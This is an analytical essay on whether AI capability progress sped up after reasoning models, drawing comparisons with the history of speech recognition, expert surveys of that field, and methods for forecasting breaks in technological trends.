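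WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted its results best. In this programming test, a model has five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not trained their models for such restricted conditions. WeirdML also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which makes an acceleration hard to detect. If the result is real, even progress in programming did not speed up under all conditions.

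### How well the finding stands up

Companies now release models more often, which can look like faster progress. Suppose ability inside the laboratories rises steadily, but releases go from one a year to one a month. The public record stays flat between releases, so it is on average six months out of date with yearly releases and two weeks with monthly ones. As that delay shrinks, the record rises faster than ability does. To account for this, the April study drew a straight line between successive records instead of treating the record as flat. Its broad conclusions also held when it used only the main numbered releases from three large developers. Neither check would show whether companies had started releasing models sooner after finishing them, which would also make the public record rise faster for a while.

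The researchers checked how much their conclusion depended on a few early models by removing single results, or blocks of a tenth of the data, and seeing whether a different curve then fit best. They describe this as an approximate technique, not a formal statistical test, and it can't make up for missing historical data.

The study does not correct for its narrow range of tasks. Its three accelerating measures concentrate on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers automatically. This makes both fields well suited to reinforcement learning, which developers use to train reasoning models by rewarding correct answers. Epoch AI warns that progress may have sped up less on work that is harder to check.

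The choice of scale is a deeper difficulty. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI ability has equal units in the way a thermometer does. Ten extra ECI points always multiply the odds of success on a given test by the same amount, but the step from 150 to 160 isn't necessarily as large an advance as the step from 130 to 140. Stretching the upper part of the scale could by itself make progress appear to accelerate.

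There is some evidence about which way METR's horizon distorts progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI models. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models made roughly the first gain between GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024, and the second over the following year or so. If Fithian is right, the horizon overstates the earlier progress, and improvement in ability sped up by more than 40%.

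### A small jump and a steeper slope

Epoch AI updated the ECI analysis with data from 1 September 2026. Since the first reasoning models in September 2024, the record has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models.

The lower rate depends partly on where the line starts. Epoch AI started it with GPT-4, which scored about three points above the fitted line and held the record for almost a year. Starting from an unusually good model makes later progress look slower. The earlier study also included models from before GPT-4, and its old rate was 8.3 points. Using that rate, the speed-up would be 1.7-fold instead of more than twofold.

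The update also makes it possible to estimate the jump in level. On 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the line for reasoning models was 4.7 points above the line for other models. That gap equals about nine months of progress at the old rate. Models scatter widely around both lines, so the jump could easily be a few points larger or smaller.

A jump would also explain why the earlier study put the bend in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model. That study's two lines had to meet, so the steeper line had to start earlier to reach September's higher scores. The two lines in the update meet in February 2024 if extended backwards, which is close to April.

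On Switchboard, as with the ECI, the change in slope contributed more than the jump in level. The switch to a deep network accounted for a quarter of the logarithmic improvement up to 2017, and the September 2024 jump accounts for about a sixth of the rise in the ECI trend from then to June 2026. The speed-ups are also similar, with errors on telephone speech falling about 2.3 times as fast after 2011 as around 2000, though both ratios depend heavily on the years compared.

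Deep networks helped first with speech and images, while reasoning models have helped most clearly on problems with checkable answers. Most language tests gained from deep networks only some years later, so progress on WeirdML, which has not accelerated, may still do so.

### Results from autumn 2026

Growth in the record ECI score has not sped up a second time, at least up to the summer of 2026. The record rose by 14.8 points a year from o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, and by 14.9 points a year from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. No model released between then and mid-August beat it, but earlier records had lasted longer.

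The steady record may hide changes at individual companies. In a November 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argued that the 2024 break was really a change at OpenAI, and that Anthropic's models sped up by a similar factor only in late 2025, perhaps because the company expanded its training of reasoning models later. The scores support much of this account. OpenAI made ten of the 13 reasoning models that set a record. Anthropic's best score rose by about 12.5 points a year from February 2024 to August 2025, then by about 21 points a year until June 2026. If each company speeds up once, the record can still rise steadily as different companies take the lead.

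Another explanation for Anthropic's faster pace is that its models now help with its research. METR examined this with access to internal data in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR found that AI might be doubling the pace of progress there. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR reports significant uncertainty about how to interpret it. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), dprkay replotted the published scores and found that they also fit a jump with the company's larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before.

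The most dramatic new figures are for pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict text. Researchers measure progress by log-perplexity, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct next piece of text, so lower is better. OpenAI published this figure for 13 models, tested on code from its own codebase. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that it fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year since, about seven times as fast.

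That looks like a much larger change than the one in 2024, but it may be a one-off. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. AI Impacts' method would not count such catching up as a jump. The data come from one company and one kind of text. Anthropic's chief scientist Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the data also leave out the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining.

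Neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index, the MCI, shows the same break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use additional output. Log-perplexity measures how well a model predicts one piece of text at a time, while on many tests the model can write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. A large improvement in prediction therefore need not improve the finished answer as much.

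In November, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, Newsroom America reports, but models did worse where success depended on judgement. METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results support Epoch AI's warning about the narrow range of tasks, but they measure the models' current ability rather than how fast they have improved.

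Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a stronger objection, using data on how employees of OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. Extrapolating from the ECI to METR's scale gives the best models of September 2026 a horizon of 26.7 hours at an 80% success rate. That is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate of about 12 minutes for its internal work. Comparing estimates for the same models reduces the ratio to 33. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. But four months is a short period, and without comparable data from before 2024, the figures can't show whether AI's progress on everyday research work sped up when reasoning models arrived.

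## What speech researchers predicted, and what happened

In late 2009, just before deep networks changed their field, speech researchers gave a median estimate of 2035 for when machines would transcribe as accurately as people. Microsoft announced human parity on Switchboard in 2016. The estimate comes from a survey repeated every six years at the same specialist workshop. *Progress and Prospects for Spoken Language Technology* (Moore and Marxer, 2023) reports the combined results, which cover what experts expected before, during and after the change.

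### Five surveys, six years apart

The engineering society IEEE runs the workshop, which is called Automatic Speech Recognition and Understanding. Respondents answered each statement in a list about the future with a year, past or future, or with "never". The list grew from 12 statements in 1997 to 30 by 2015, and the old ones stayed on it, so the answers can be compared over time. The table gives the median years for two of the statements.

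| Survey | Respondents | Accuracy equals an average human transcriber's | "Never" | Most recognisers have abandoned HMMs | "Never" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 81 | 2020 | 9% | not asked | – |
| 2003 | 105 | 2030 | 19% | 2040 | 41% |
| 2009 | 127 | 2035 | 19% | 2033 | 29% |
| 2015 | 61 | 2030 | 4% | 2025 | 9% |
| 2021 | 21 | 2030 | 0% | 2025 | 0% |

Attendees at the 1997 workshop found the survey results so gloomy that they agreed not to publish them, for fear of what funding agencies might think. Moore (2005) published them eight years later in *Results from a Survey of Attendees at ASRU 1997 and 2003*.

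Across the 12 original statements, the median answer was 13 years ahead in 1997, 17 in 2003 and 19 in 2009. After twelve years of research, respondents thought most of these events were further away than at the start. Moore (2011), in *Progress and prospects for speech technology*, concluded that the future appeared "generally no nearer". The 2009 answers showed no correlation between optimism and years spent in the field.

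The distance then fell to 10 years in 2015 and 9 in 2021. The share of respondents who said there would never be "no more need for speech research" fell from 79% in 2009 to 14% in 2021.

The medians are rough. An earlier paper by Moore and Marxer, also titled *Progress and Prospects for Spoken Language Technology*, covers the first four surveys and gives the earliest and latest answers. The 2009 answers for human accuracy ranged from 2010 to the year 5000. Moore and Marxer acknowledge that some people may have answered whimsically. Respondents also favored round numbers, and 2050 was popular in all four surveys.

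The 2021 survey is the weakest because only 21 people answered it. If 13% of the community had still believed that HMMs would never go away, a random sample of 21 would have included none of them about one time in twenty. The fall in "never" answers from 9% in 2015 to zero in 2021 could be chance, but the fall from 29% in 2009 is too large to be.

### The component that was not on the list

The 2009 respondents answered shortly before the workshop that December. That year, Mohamed, Dahl and Hinton reported their first phone recognition results with a deep network, and within two years Microsoft's network had cut errors on Switchboard by about a third.

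None of the 26 statements in the 2009 survey mentioned neural networks, and the six new ones were about mobile phones. Two older statements concerned HMMs and n-gram language models, but neural networks first replaced a different component, the Gaussian mixture. The hybrids of 2011 kept both the HMM and the n-grams, so a respondent who expected HMMs to last until 2033 could have read Microsoft's paper that year and still given the same answer.

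Recognisers did eventually move away from HMMs. The recogniser with the lowest error rate on Hub5'00-SWB in 2017 still used them, but IBM's record system of 2021 did not. Nobody has counted how many working recognisers still contain an HMM, but the median of 2025 from the last two surveys looks about right. If so, the 2009 median was about eight years too late, a modest error of timing. The 29% who answered "never" made a more serious mistake, because they assumed the field's main method was permanent.

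Respondents expected n-grams to last even longer. In 2003, their median prediction for when most systems would have abandoned n-grams was 2100, and 47% said it would never happen. By 2015, the median prediction was 2030, and the share answering "never" had dropped to 9%.

Some of the field's leaders had encouraged this view. Moore's *Progress & Prospects in Speech Technology* includes a timeline that quotes Fred Jelinek, who had led IBM's early work on statistical recognition. In the mid-1990s Jelinek thought it "quite probable that HMMs are like the wheel", a perfect machine for the task, but he saw a weakness in that nobody knew how to learn an HMM's structure from data. The timeline also includes a warning from the same period by Hervé Bourlard, Hynek Hermansky and Nelson Morgan that pursuing only what lowers the word error rate often suppresses innovation. Morgan had built some of the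 neural hybrids of around 1990, which were vulnerable to this pressure because they needed years of work and much faster chips before they beat a well-tuned Gaussian mixture.

By the time of the 2003 survey, researchers were openly expressing doubts. One panel at that year's workshop discussed whether anything was fundamentally wrong with HMMs, and another discussed when speech companies would start hiring again. Being unhappy with HMMs evidently didn't help researchers predict what would replace them.

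Moore and Marxer suggest that two developments between 2009 and 2015, deep learning and the 2011 launch of Apple's voice assistant Siri, restored confidence. The survey can't separate their effects.

### Why human accuracy stayed nine years away

In 2015, speech researchers' median prediction for when machines would match a human transcriber was 2030, and in 2021 it was still 2030. Between those years, Microsoft announced that its recogniser had reached human parity on the Switchboard benchmark, and the recogniser then matched the best transcriber IBM could find. A few researchers had answered "never" in 2015, but none did in 2021.

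The main reason is probably the wording, which requires only that accuracy "equals that of the average (individual) human transcriber" and does not specify a test. Someone thinking of Switchboard could have answered 2016 or 2017, while someone thinking of a noisy meeting or an unfamiliar accent had good reason to choose a later date. Soon after the parity announcements, *Speech Recognition Is Not Solved* (2017) similarly distinguished recognition that works for some people most of the time from recognition that works for everyone all of the time. Even on telephone calls, IBM's 2021 system made more errors than people did on the recordings from 2002 to 2004.

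The respondents also seem to have been slow to say that a statement had come true. In 2021 their median year for voice recognition being "commonly available at home" was 2022, although Amazon's Echo speaker had been on general sale since 2015. Their median year for all mobile devices having speech recognition built in was 2025. The number nine may mean little anyway, since the median was 2030 for seven of the thirty statements.

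Whisper came out the year after the last survey. On 25 varied recordings, four professional transcription services were only a fraction of a percentage point more accurate than Whisper. If that is a fair test of "an average human transcriber", machines met the standard in about 2022, and the closest of the five medians was the first, from 1997. The 1997 respondents could not have foreseen how it would happen, so luck must have played a large part. Later respondents made less accurate predictions even though they knew more. They had just lived through a slow period and apparently expected it to continue.

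Xuedong Huang, Microsoft's chief speech scientist, was much more accurate on the narrow question. According to Moore's timeline, he said in January 2016 that recognition would match human performance within three years. Microsoft announced that it had done so that October. Huang presumably knew of results that others had not seen, and his colleagues later chose the test and hired the transcribers. The workshop survey, taken a few weeks before his remark, had given 2030 as the date for human accuracy. The two forecasts differ by more than a decade mostly because they reflect different views of what Switchboard measures. Both could be right if the respondents meant all speech and Huang meant a benchmark.

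### Moore's extrapolations

Roger Moore, who ran the surveys, also made his own forecasts. In *A Comparison of the Data Requirements of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems and Human Listeners* (2003), he asked how much training speech a recogniser would need to match a person. He took results from two studies of broadcast news, in which other researchers had trained recognisers on 12 minutes to 140 hours of speech, and plotted the error rate against the logarithm of the hours. The points lay close to straight lines, which he extended to zero errors. This gave 600,000 to 800,000 hours for one study and 3 to 10 million for the other.

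For comparison, he estimated that a person has heard about 1,000 hours of speech by age two, 10,000 by age ten and 150,000 by age 80. The recognisers would therefore need between 4 and 70 lifetimes of listening.

Whisper was trained on 680,000 hours of audio, at the lower end of Moore's range, and about 440,000 of those hours were English speech with English transcripts. Extending a line through the last three points of Moore's best-documented series gives an error rate of about 1% at that amount. Whisper got 2.7% of the words wrong on clean audiobooks, and several times that share on average in other English tests. These tests did not use broadcast news, and several are harder, but nothing suggests that errors were about to disappear.

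The reason is visible in the numbers Moore used. The table shows the series in which the training speech had human transcripts.

| Hours of training speech | Word error rate | Points gained per doubling since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 53.1% | – |
| 1 | 33.3% | 8.5 |
| 33 | 20.7% | 2.5 |
| 67 | 19.1% | 1.6 |
| 123 | 18.0% | 1.3 |

The gains shrink at every step, so a power law with a floor fits the points better than a straight line. Moore called the relationship "near linear", which is reasonable for the points from 33 hours upwards, but a line fitted to those points could not be reliably extrapolated to several thousand times as many hours.

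Moore offered the extrapolation as an argument, not as a forecast that anyone would collect so much speech. He argued that asking for more and more data was a dead end and that the field needed a method that would "alter the slope", and he was right. In 2021 IBM set its Switchboard record with about 2,000 hours of training speech, much less than Moore estimated a ten-year-old has heard.

Moore was wrong about what the new method would be like. In *Research Challenges in the Automation of Spoken Language Interaction* (2005), he wanted researchers to escape "the data-driven stranglehold" and build on the processes behind human speech. The successful networks instead learned nearly everything from recordings and text, without the phones (individual speech sounds) and pronouncing dictionaries that linguists had supplied.

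The same 2005 paper has a second extrapolation, based on a popular rule that errors fell by 10% a year. Moore had calculated that error rates needed to fall to a fifth of their level before dictation could compete with other ways of entering text. The rule gave dates of 2009 for read newspaper text and 2012 for conversation. He distrusted the method because it also implied that machines had mastered spoken letters of the alphabet by 1995, which they had not.

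His distrust was justified. At 10% a year, a fivefold reduction takes about 15 years. On Hub5'00-SWB, a 4.5-fold reduction took 21 years, from 2000 to 2021, or about 7% a year. Progress was therefore slower than the mechanical rule implied, but faster than most of the experts in the surveys expected.

### A floor of 20% to 50%

By January 2012, Moore had become even more pessimistic. Grace reports that in a talk that month, he said transcription progress was slowing and error rates for conversational speech appeared to be approaching a floor of 20% to 50%.

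This was already out of date for telephone calls. IBM's and Microsoft's systems had both reached error rates below 20%, and Microsoft's had done so only five months before the talk. Moore's timeline lists Microsoft's result under August 2011 as a claimed breakthrough. By 2015, the record error rate on Switchboard was below 10%.

The range fits other kinds of conversation better. Even in 2022, Whisper's error rate was within it for meetings recorded with a distant microphone. Such error rates were normal for difficult recordings in 2012 and persisted for at least a decade. The mistake was to treat the level at which one technology had stalled as a limit on the task. Grace doesn't name a test, so it is hard to say how much of the disagreement comes from the choice of recordings.

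Three years later, Moore took a very different view. On a slide in his January lecture *Beyond Siri* (Moore, 2015), he described automatic speech recognition as "effectively a solved problem", arguing that the open challenge was to work out why someone had said something and how to respond. But the best systems still made about twice as many errors as people on Switchboard, and recognition of harder recordings was far from solved. By the end of that year, respondents to his own survey still put human accuracy 15 years away. Moore's 2012 and 2015 remarks span almost the whole range of possible opinion, although the word error rate on Switchboard had fallen by only about a third between them.

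### Ernest Davis on plateaus

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, made a broader version of the same argument. In *The Singularity and the State of the Art in Artificial Intelligence*, an essay first written in May 2012, Davis (2013) wrote that software for vision and language tends to "plateau out at a level considerably below human abilities". He thought that beyond that point, improving from 60% to 62% took months of work, a vast new data set and immense computing power.

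His examples came from leading conferences of 2010 and 2011. One program could tell ducks, herons, hawks, owls and songbirds apart in photographs about 40% of the time. Another found the words that reported an event in a news story, such as a death, with a score of 56.9 out of 100. He allowed exceptions, and dictation was nearly one, with error rates of 1% to 5% under favourable conditions.

In an email that Grace prints, Davis described how he thought a plateau forms. First, a nearly trivial method gets a fairly good score. For example, assuming that "he" or "it" refers to the last suitable noun gives the right answer 75% or 80% of the time. A moderate effort then makes the easy improvements. After that, researchers apply a lot of data and machine learning to the task, and their gains steadily shrink. He mentioned a translation system that had scored 0.37 on the BLEU scale, compared with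 its competitor's 0.35, and a colleague's comment that two points were really hard to get.

This was a fair description of the previous decade. It also largely fit speech recognition from 2005 to 2009 and image recognition in the contests of 2010 and 2011. But it soon proved a poor guide to the next few years. AlexNet won the ImageNet contest five months after Davis first wrote the essay, and by late 2016 Google was replacing its phrase-based translator with a much more accurate neural one.

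In the email, Davis called the first of these startling, although he placed it in a different contest. He also wrote in the essay that a conceptual breakthrough could transform the field, but that nobody could estimate the chances of one. He considered it very unlikely that computing power, big data and incremental advances alone would bring radical change.

Whether this forecast was wrong depends on what counts as a breakthrough. The early successes of deep learning combined old network designs with faster chips, more data and a few refinements, which looks very much like the combination Davis had dismissed. He could still be considered right if deep learning was a new idea, but the record up to 2012 gives little support for that view. The transformer, introduced in 2017, supports it better.

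### Kurzweil's dates

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil was much more optimistic. In 2003 Moore added six of Kurzweil's published predictions to the survey. The table compares Kurzweil's dates with the respondents' medians.

| Prediction | Kurzweil | 2003 survey | 2021 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines answer the telephone and ask callers what they want | 2000s | 2015 | 2030 |
| Telephones translate between speakers of different languages | 2000s | 2030 | 2034 |
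| People create most text by dictation | 2009 | 2100 | 2050 |
| Most routine business transactions are with a virtual personality | 2009 | 2043 | 2070 |
| Most interaction with computers is by gesture and speech | 2019 | 2053 | 2050 |
| Pocket listening machines for the hearing impaired are common | 2019 | 2020 | 2026 |

The 2003 respondents gave a later date than Kurzweil for all six events, and the 2021 respondents still put all six in the future. The last row may make Kurzweil's prediction look more accurate than it was, because Moore's 2005 paper lists "listening machines for the deaf" among his predictions for 2009, ten years earlier than the date in the survey.

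Kurzweil came closest on translation. Microsoft launched Skype Translator, which translated spoken calls, in December 2014, about five years after the end of the decade he predicted and 15 years before the respondents' median. The 2021 respondents put the event in 2034, so they apparently had something better or more widespread in mind.

Kurzweil's least accurate predictions were about what most people would do. Moore's timeline records a Stanford study of August 2016 that found speech recognition faster than typing, yet people went on typing. One survey respondent said that users are often not skilled at composing clear sentences aloud, and others mentioned privacy. Kurzweil had reasoned from the growth of computing power, which is little help in predicting when people would rather talk than type.

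Experts also expected people to adopt speech technology sooner than they did, and better recognition could not make their forecasts come true on time. In 1997 the median forecast was that booking flights by voice over the telephone would be normal by 2007, and 5% of respondents said it never would be. By 2015 the median had moved to 2032 and 41% said never, because websites had taken over the job. In 2008 Bill Gates expected that within five years people would do more internet searches by speech than by typing.

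### A milestone with accents and noise

Machine learning researchers surveyed in 2016 were asked when a system would be able to transcribe speech in a variety of accents and in a noisy place as well as a typical person can. Their median estimate was about eight years, or roughly 2024. A year earlier, the speech specialists had predicted 2030 for a statement that mentioned neither accents nor noise. Part of the difference may be that the machine learning researchers only had to say when a leading laboratory could do it.

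Machines had not met this target when the researchers answered. On speech recorded in noisy places, Baidu's Deep Speech 2 had made almost twice as many errors as paid online workers. By 2022 Whisper had nearly matched professional transcription services, and a typical person is probably less accurate than a professional. Machines therefore probably reached the target around 2022, about two years early, for recordings with moderate noise and familiar accents.

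The case is weaker for loud rooms, distant microphones and less common accents, where Whisper's error rates were several times higher. People also make more errors in those conditions, so a high error rate alone doesn't show that a machine is less accurate than a person. To settle the matter, ordinary listeners and a current recogniser would have to transcribe the same noisy, accented recordings.

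## Forecasting when the trend itself may change

Speech researchers surveyed in 2009 expected machines to match human transcribers in about 2035. A more systematic forecaster could have extrapolated the error rate over time or as a function of the amount of training speech or computing, or counted how often other technologies had departed from their trends. None of these methods would have predicted the 5.1% word error rate that Microsoft reached on the Hub5'00-SWB benchmark in 2017, but they would have been wrong in different ways.

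### Three forecasts from 2009

Extrapolating performance over time requires only past scores. Cambridge had cut the error rate from 19.3% in 2000 to 16.4% in 2002. Spread over the nine years to 2009, that is a fall of 1.8% a year, which gives a forecast of 14.2% for 2017. A forecaster who thought the lull after 2002 was temporary could have used the 2000 to 2002 rate of 8% a year and predicted 8.4%. The field's popular rule of a 10% fall each year gives 7.1%, still nearly 40% more errors than Microsoft's system made.

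Extrapolating from the amount of training data gives a similar forecast. Training IBM's Gaussian-mixture system on about six times as much speech had removed 14% of its errors. Assuming another sixfold increase by 2017, the forecast is an error rate of about 14%. If errors fall as a power law, reaching 5.1% would have taken roughly 700,000 times as much speech. The forecaster would at least have learned that more recordings alone would not bring Gaussian mixtures to that rate.

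The weakness of this method is that the curve describes one technology rather than the task itself. It can work very well within one technology, as it did for Baidu's Deep Speech 2, but in 2009 nobody had such a curve for deep networks transcribing telephone calls.

Counting past breaks in the trend would have given the probability of another, but not an error rate. The forecaster would also have had to decide what counts as a break. The 2011 network beat the best Gaussian-mixture result by only a few years' worth of progress, so a count of large jumps would have left it out, even though the yearly pace of progress changed.

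### How often technologies jump

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports on AI Impacts' search for sudden jumps in 37 technological trends (the published tables list 38). Ten events each brought more than a century of progress at the old rate in one step, and another five brought between ten and a hundred years. Grace calls these jumps "robust" because the earlier trend was clear enough to make the departure unmistakable. Another 48 events departed from trends that were too short, noisy or irregular to extrapolate reliably.

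Explosives are an extreme case. Over about a thousand years, they went from half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to twice its power. In 1945, the first nuclear weapons reached about 4,500 times its power. The two AI trends in the study, chess ratings and results in the ImageNet contest that AlexNet won, had no jump equal to even ten years of progress at the earlier rate.

For its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), AI Impacts collected suspected jumps from the researchers' own knowledge, online searches and outside suggestions, then chose measures for which they could find data. This search found more jumps than a random sample would contain, and the researchers describe the resulting frequency as a loose upper bound. About a third of the trends had at least one large robust jump, and the average rate was 0.1% per trend per year.

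Nuño Sempere's *A prior for technological discontinuities* starts instead from 50 technologies that he considered roughly randomly chosen. Between four and twelve of them (8% to 24%) had big jumps. For technologies that have a big jump at some point, he estimates a yearly chance of about 1%, five times AI Impacts' figure for the same group. Replying to *Conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism*, he objected that the true frequency is much higher than the 5% mentioned throughout that discussion. His upper figure supports this, but his lower one gives little support, because even if the true share were 5%, a random sample of 50 would contain four or more cases about one time in four.

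The yearly rates are hard to compare because AI Impacts' histories are so long. The history of the tallest structure, for example, includes seven thousand years in which the record rose from five metres to thirteen. Most of the jumps happened after 1800, so an average over the whole history probably understates the rate for a modern technology.

The assumed shape of the trend also affects how unusual a development looks. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship launched in the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size. But warships had been growing along a hyperbola, a curve that gets steeper as it approaches a fixed date, and the ship was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that trend.

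Grace's count of changes in the rate of progress is more useful for speech recognition. Fifteen of the trends had a fairly sharp change, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. For example, the highest temperature at which a material could superconduct rose by 0.41 degrees a year before a new material arrived in 1987, and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. Grace describes the link as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a forecaster who sees a jump should also expect faster progress to follow.

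Anyone watching a rival technology could have seen some jumps coming. Rocket speeds were rising faster than aeroplane speeds, but rockets could not set a record for crossing the Atlantic until they had the range to cross it. Similarly, a neural hybrid at the 1996 summer workshop still made far more errors than the conventional speech recognition systems, so a chart of record scores would have left it out. A forecaster would have needed a series of such results to see how fast neural networks were catching up, but few groups were producing them.

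### A forecast that allows for a break

Suppose a recogniser's error rate is 20% and has been falling by 5% a year. Each year there is also a 5% chance that a new method arrives, after which errors permanently fall by 17% a year. These numbers are illustrative, although errors on Hub5'00-SWB did fall by 17% a year from 2011 to 2017.

The chance of at least one switch in ten years is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

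Without a switch, the error rate after ten years is 20% × 0.95¹⁰, or about 12%. If the switch comes at once, it is 20% × 0.83¹⁰, or about 3%. With n years at the faster pace, it is

20% × 0.95^(10 − n) × 0.83ⁿ

| First year at the faster pace | Probability | Error rate after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| None within ten years | 60% | 12.0% |
| Years 8 to 10 | 10% | 8.0% to 10.5% |
| Years 5 to 7 | 12% | 5.3% to 7.0% |
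| Years 2 to 4 | 14% | 3.6% to 4.7% |
| Year 1 | 5% | 3.1% |

The median forecast is 12%, the same as the old trend predicts, and it stays on that trend until the fourteenth year, when the chance of a switch passes one half. But there is a 23% chance that the error rate will be below 6%, half the median. The average over all the cases is 9.5%, which poorly describes the most likely outcome.

A second forecaster, who has never considered a break in the trend, also gives a central estimate of 12%, but with a range of plus or minus one point. If the result is 3.6%, both central estimates are wrong by the same amount, so a comparison of those alone would rate the forecasters equally. But the first forecaster had given a result that low about a one-in-ten chance, while the second had almost ruled it out. One such surprise doesn't show that the first forecaster was badly calibrated, because outcomes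 that a well-calibrated forecaster gives a one-in-ten chance should happen about one time in ten.

Checking calibration therefore takes many fairly independent forecasts. If one new method speeds up progress on twenty tests, a forecaster who did not foresee it will be wrong on all twenty for the same reason.

A forecaster also has to decide when a good year means that the pace has changed. Suppose an unusually large drop in errors happens by luck in 10% of slow years, and happens in 50% of fast years. Starting from a 5% chance that progress has switched from slow to fast, one such drop raises the probability to 21%, and a second in a row raises it to 62%. On these assumptions, AI Impacts' rule of waiting for two surprises before drawing a new trend is sensible, though it delays recognizing a real change by a year.

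### Were forecasts of AI benchmarks too low?

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best scores on several AI tests, including MATH, a set of problems from mathematics contests, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams. Forecasters on the platform Hypermind predicted 12.7% on MATH for the end of June 2022. The result was 50.3%, mostly because of one new Google model, Minerva. Hypermind's software limited how widely forecasters could spread their probabilities, but one participant, commenting on *AI forecasting one year in*, thought the result would very probably have been beyond his 95th percentile even without that limit.

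The next year's results were less one-sided. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) scored the forecasts made in 2022, including his own. The 2023 result on MATH, 69.6%, was at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result was at the 66th, so he had expected slightly too much progress on MATH and too little on MMLU. The crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus did about as well. Superforecasters, people with strong records on general questions, expected too little progress.

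Steinhardt had published his reasoning, which combined the overall trend with a list of specific possible improvements. He had expected only some of these improvements to happen, but most did. He had also forgotten that larger models would train on more data. He thought the experts had done well partly because they put in effort, since his poor impression of them a year earlier had come from informal conversations.

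In 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts took part in a larger tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the average probabilities they assigned to four AI results that were later achieved.

| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
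| Gold-medal standard at the mathematics olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If the four results were independent, the chance of all four would be about one in 32,000 by the superforecasters' estimates. But all four came from better language models, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones. The forecasters expected far more progress in green hydrogen and carbon capture than there was, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. On the 38 questions that had been settled, individual forecasters were also no more accurate than a program that extended the current trend.

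Forecasts for 2025 were better. The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, surveyed 421 people around the end of 2024. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the survey's median forecasts with the actual results.

| Test | Best score when surveyed | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
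| RE-Bench, machine learning research | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, computer security | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, using a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

Two medians were almost exactly right, two were too low and one was too high. At about the time of the survey, OpenAI's o3 model raised the starting scores to 71.7% on SWE-Bench Verified and 24% on FrontierMath, so some respondents had a better starting point than others.

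The clearest example of a forecast that overestimated progress is *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI systems take over AI research within two years. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), written by the scenario's creators, found that measurable progress had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. The scenario predicted a top score of 85% on SWE-Bench Verified by the middle of 2025, but the best score then was 74.5%.

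In 2026 most forecasts were again too low. On 14 January Cotra predicted that the best 50% time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, and she added a little in case the recent faster pace was real. By 5 March she had abandoned that forecast and was guessing more than 100 hours. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert predicted a horizon of 3.4 hours by December at an 80% success rate. METR reported a model with a horizon of 3.1 hours at that success rate before the survey closed.

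The biggest forecasting errors were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). The panel in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help solve one, by 2040. In September 2026 OpenAI published its AI system's computer-checked solution to one of these problems, the Navier–Stokes problem on fluid flow. Todd had expected AI to score 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026, but the best score was 94% by September.

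Todd's explanation of his errors fits the worked example. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster pace since 2024 would last, so he often put his forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. A single number halfway between two scenarios is likely to be wrong whichever happens. Giving both scenarios, each with a probability, would have preserved the information that the midpoint leaves out.

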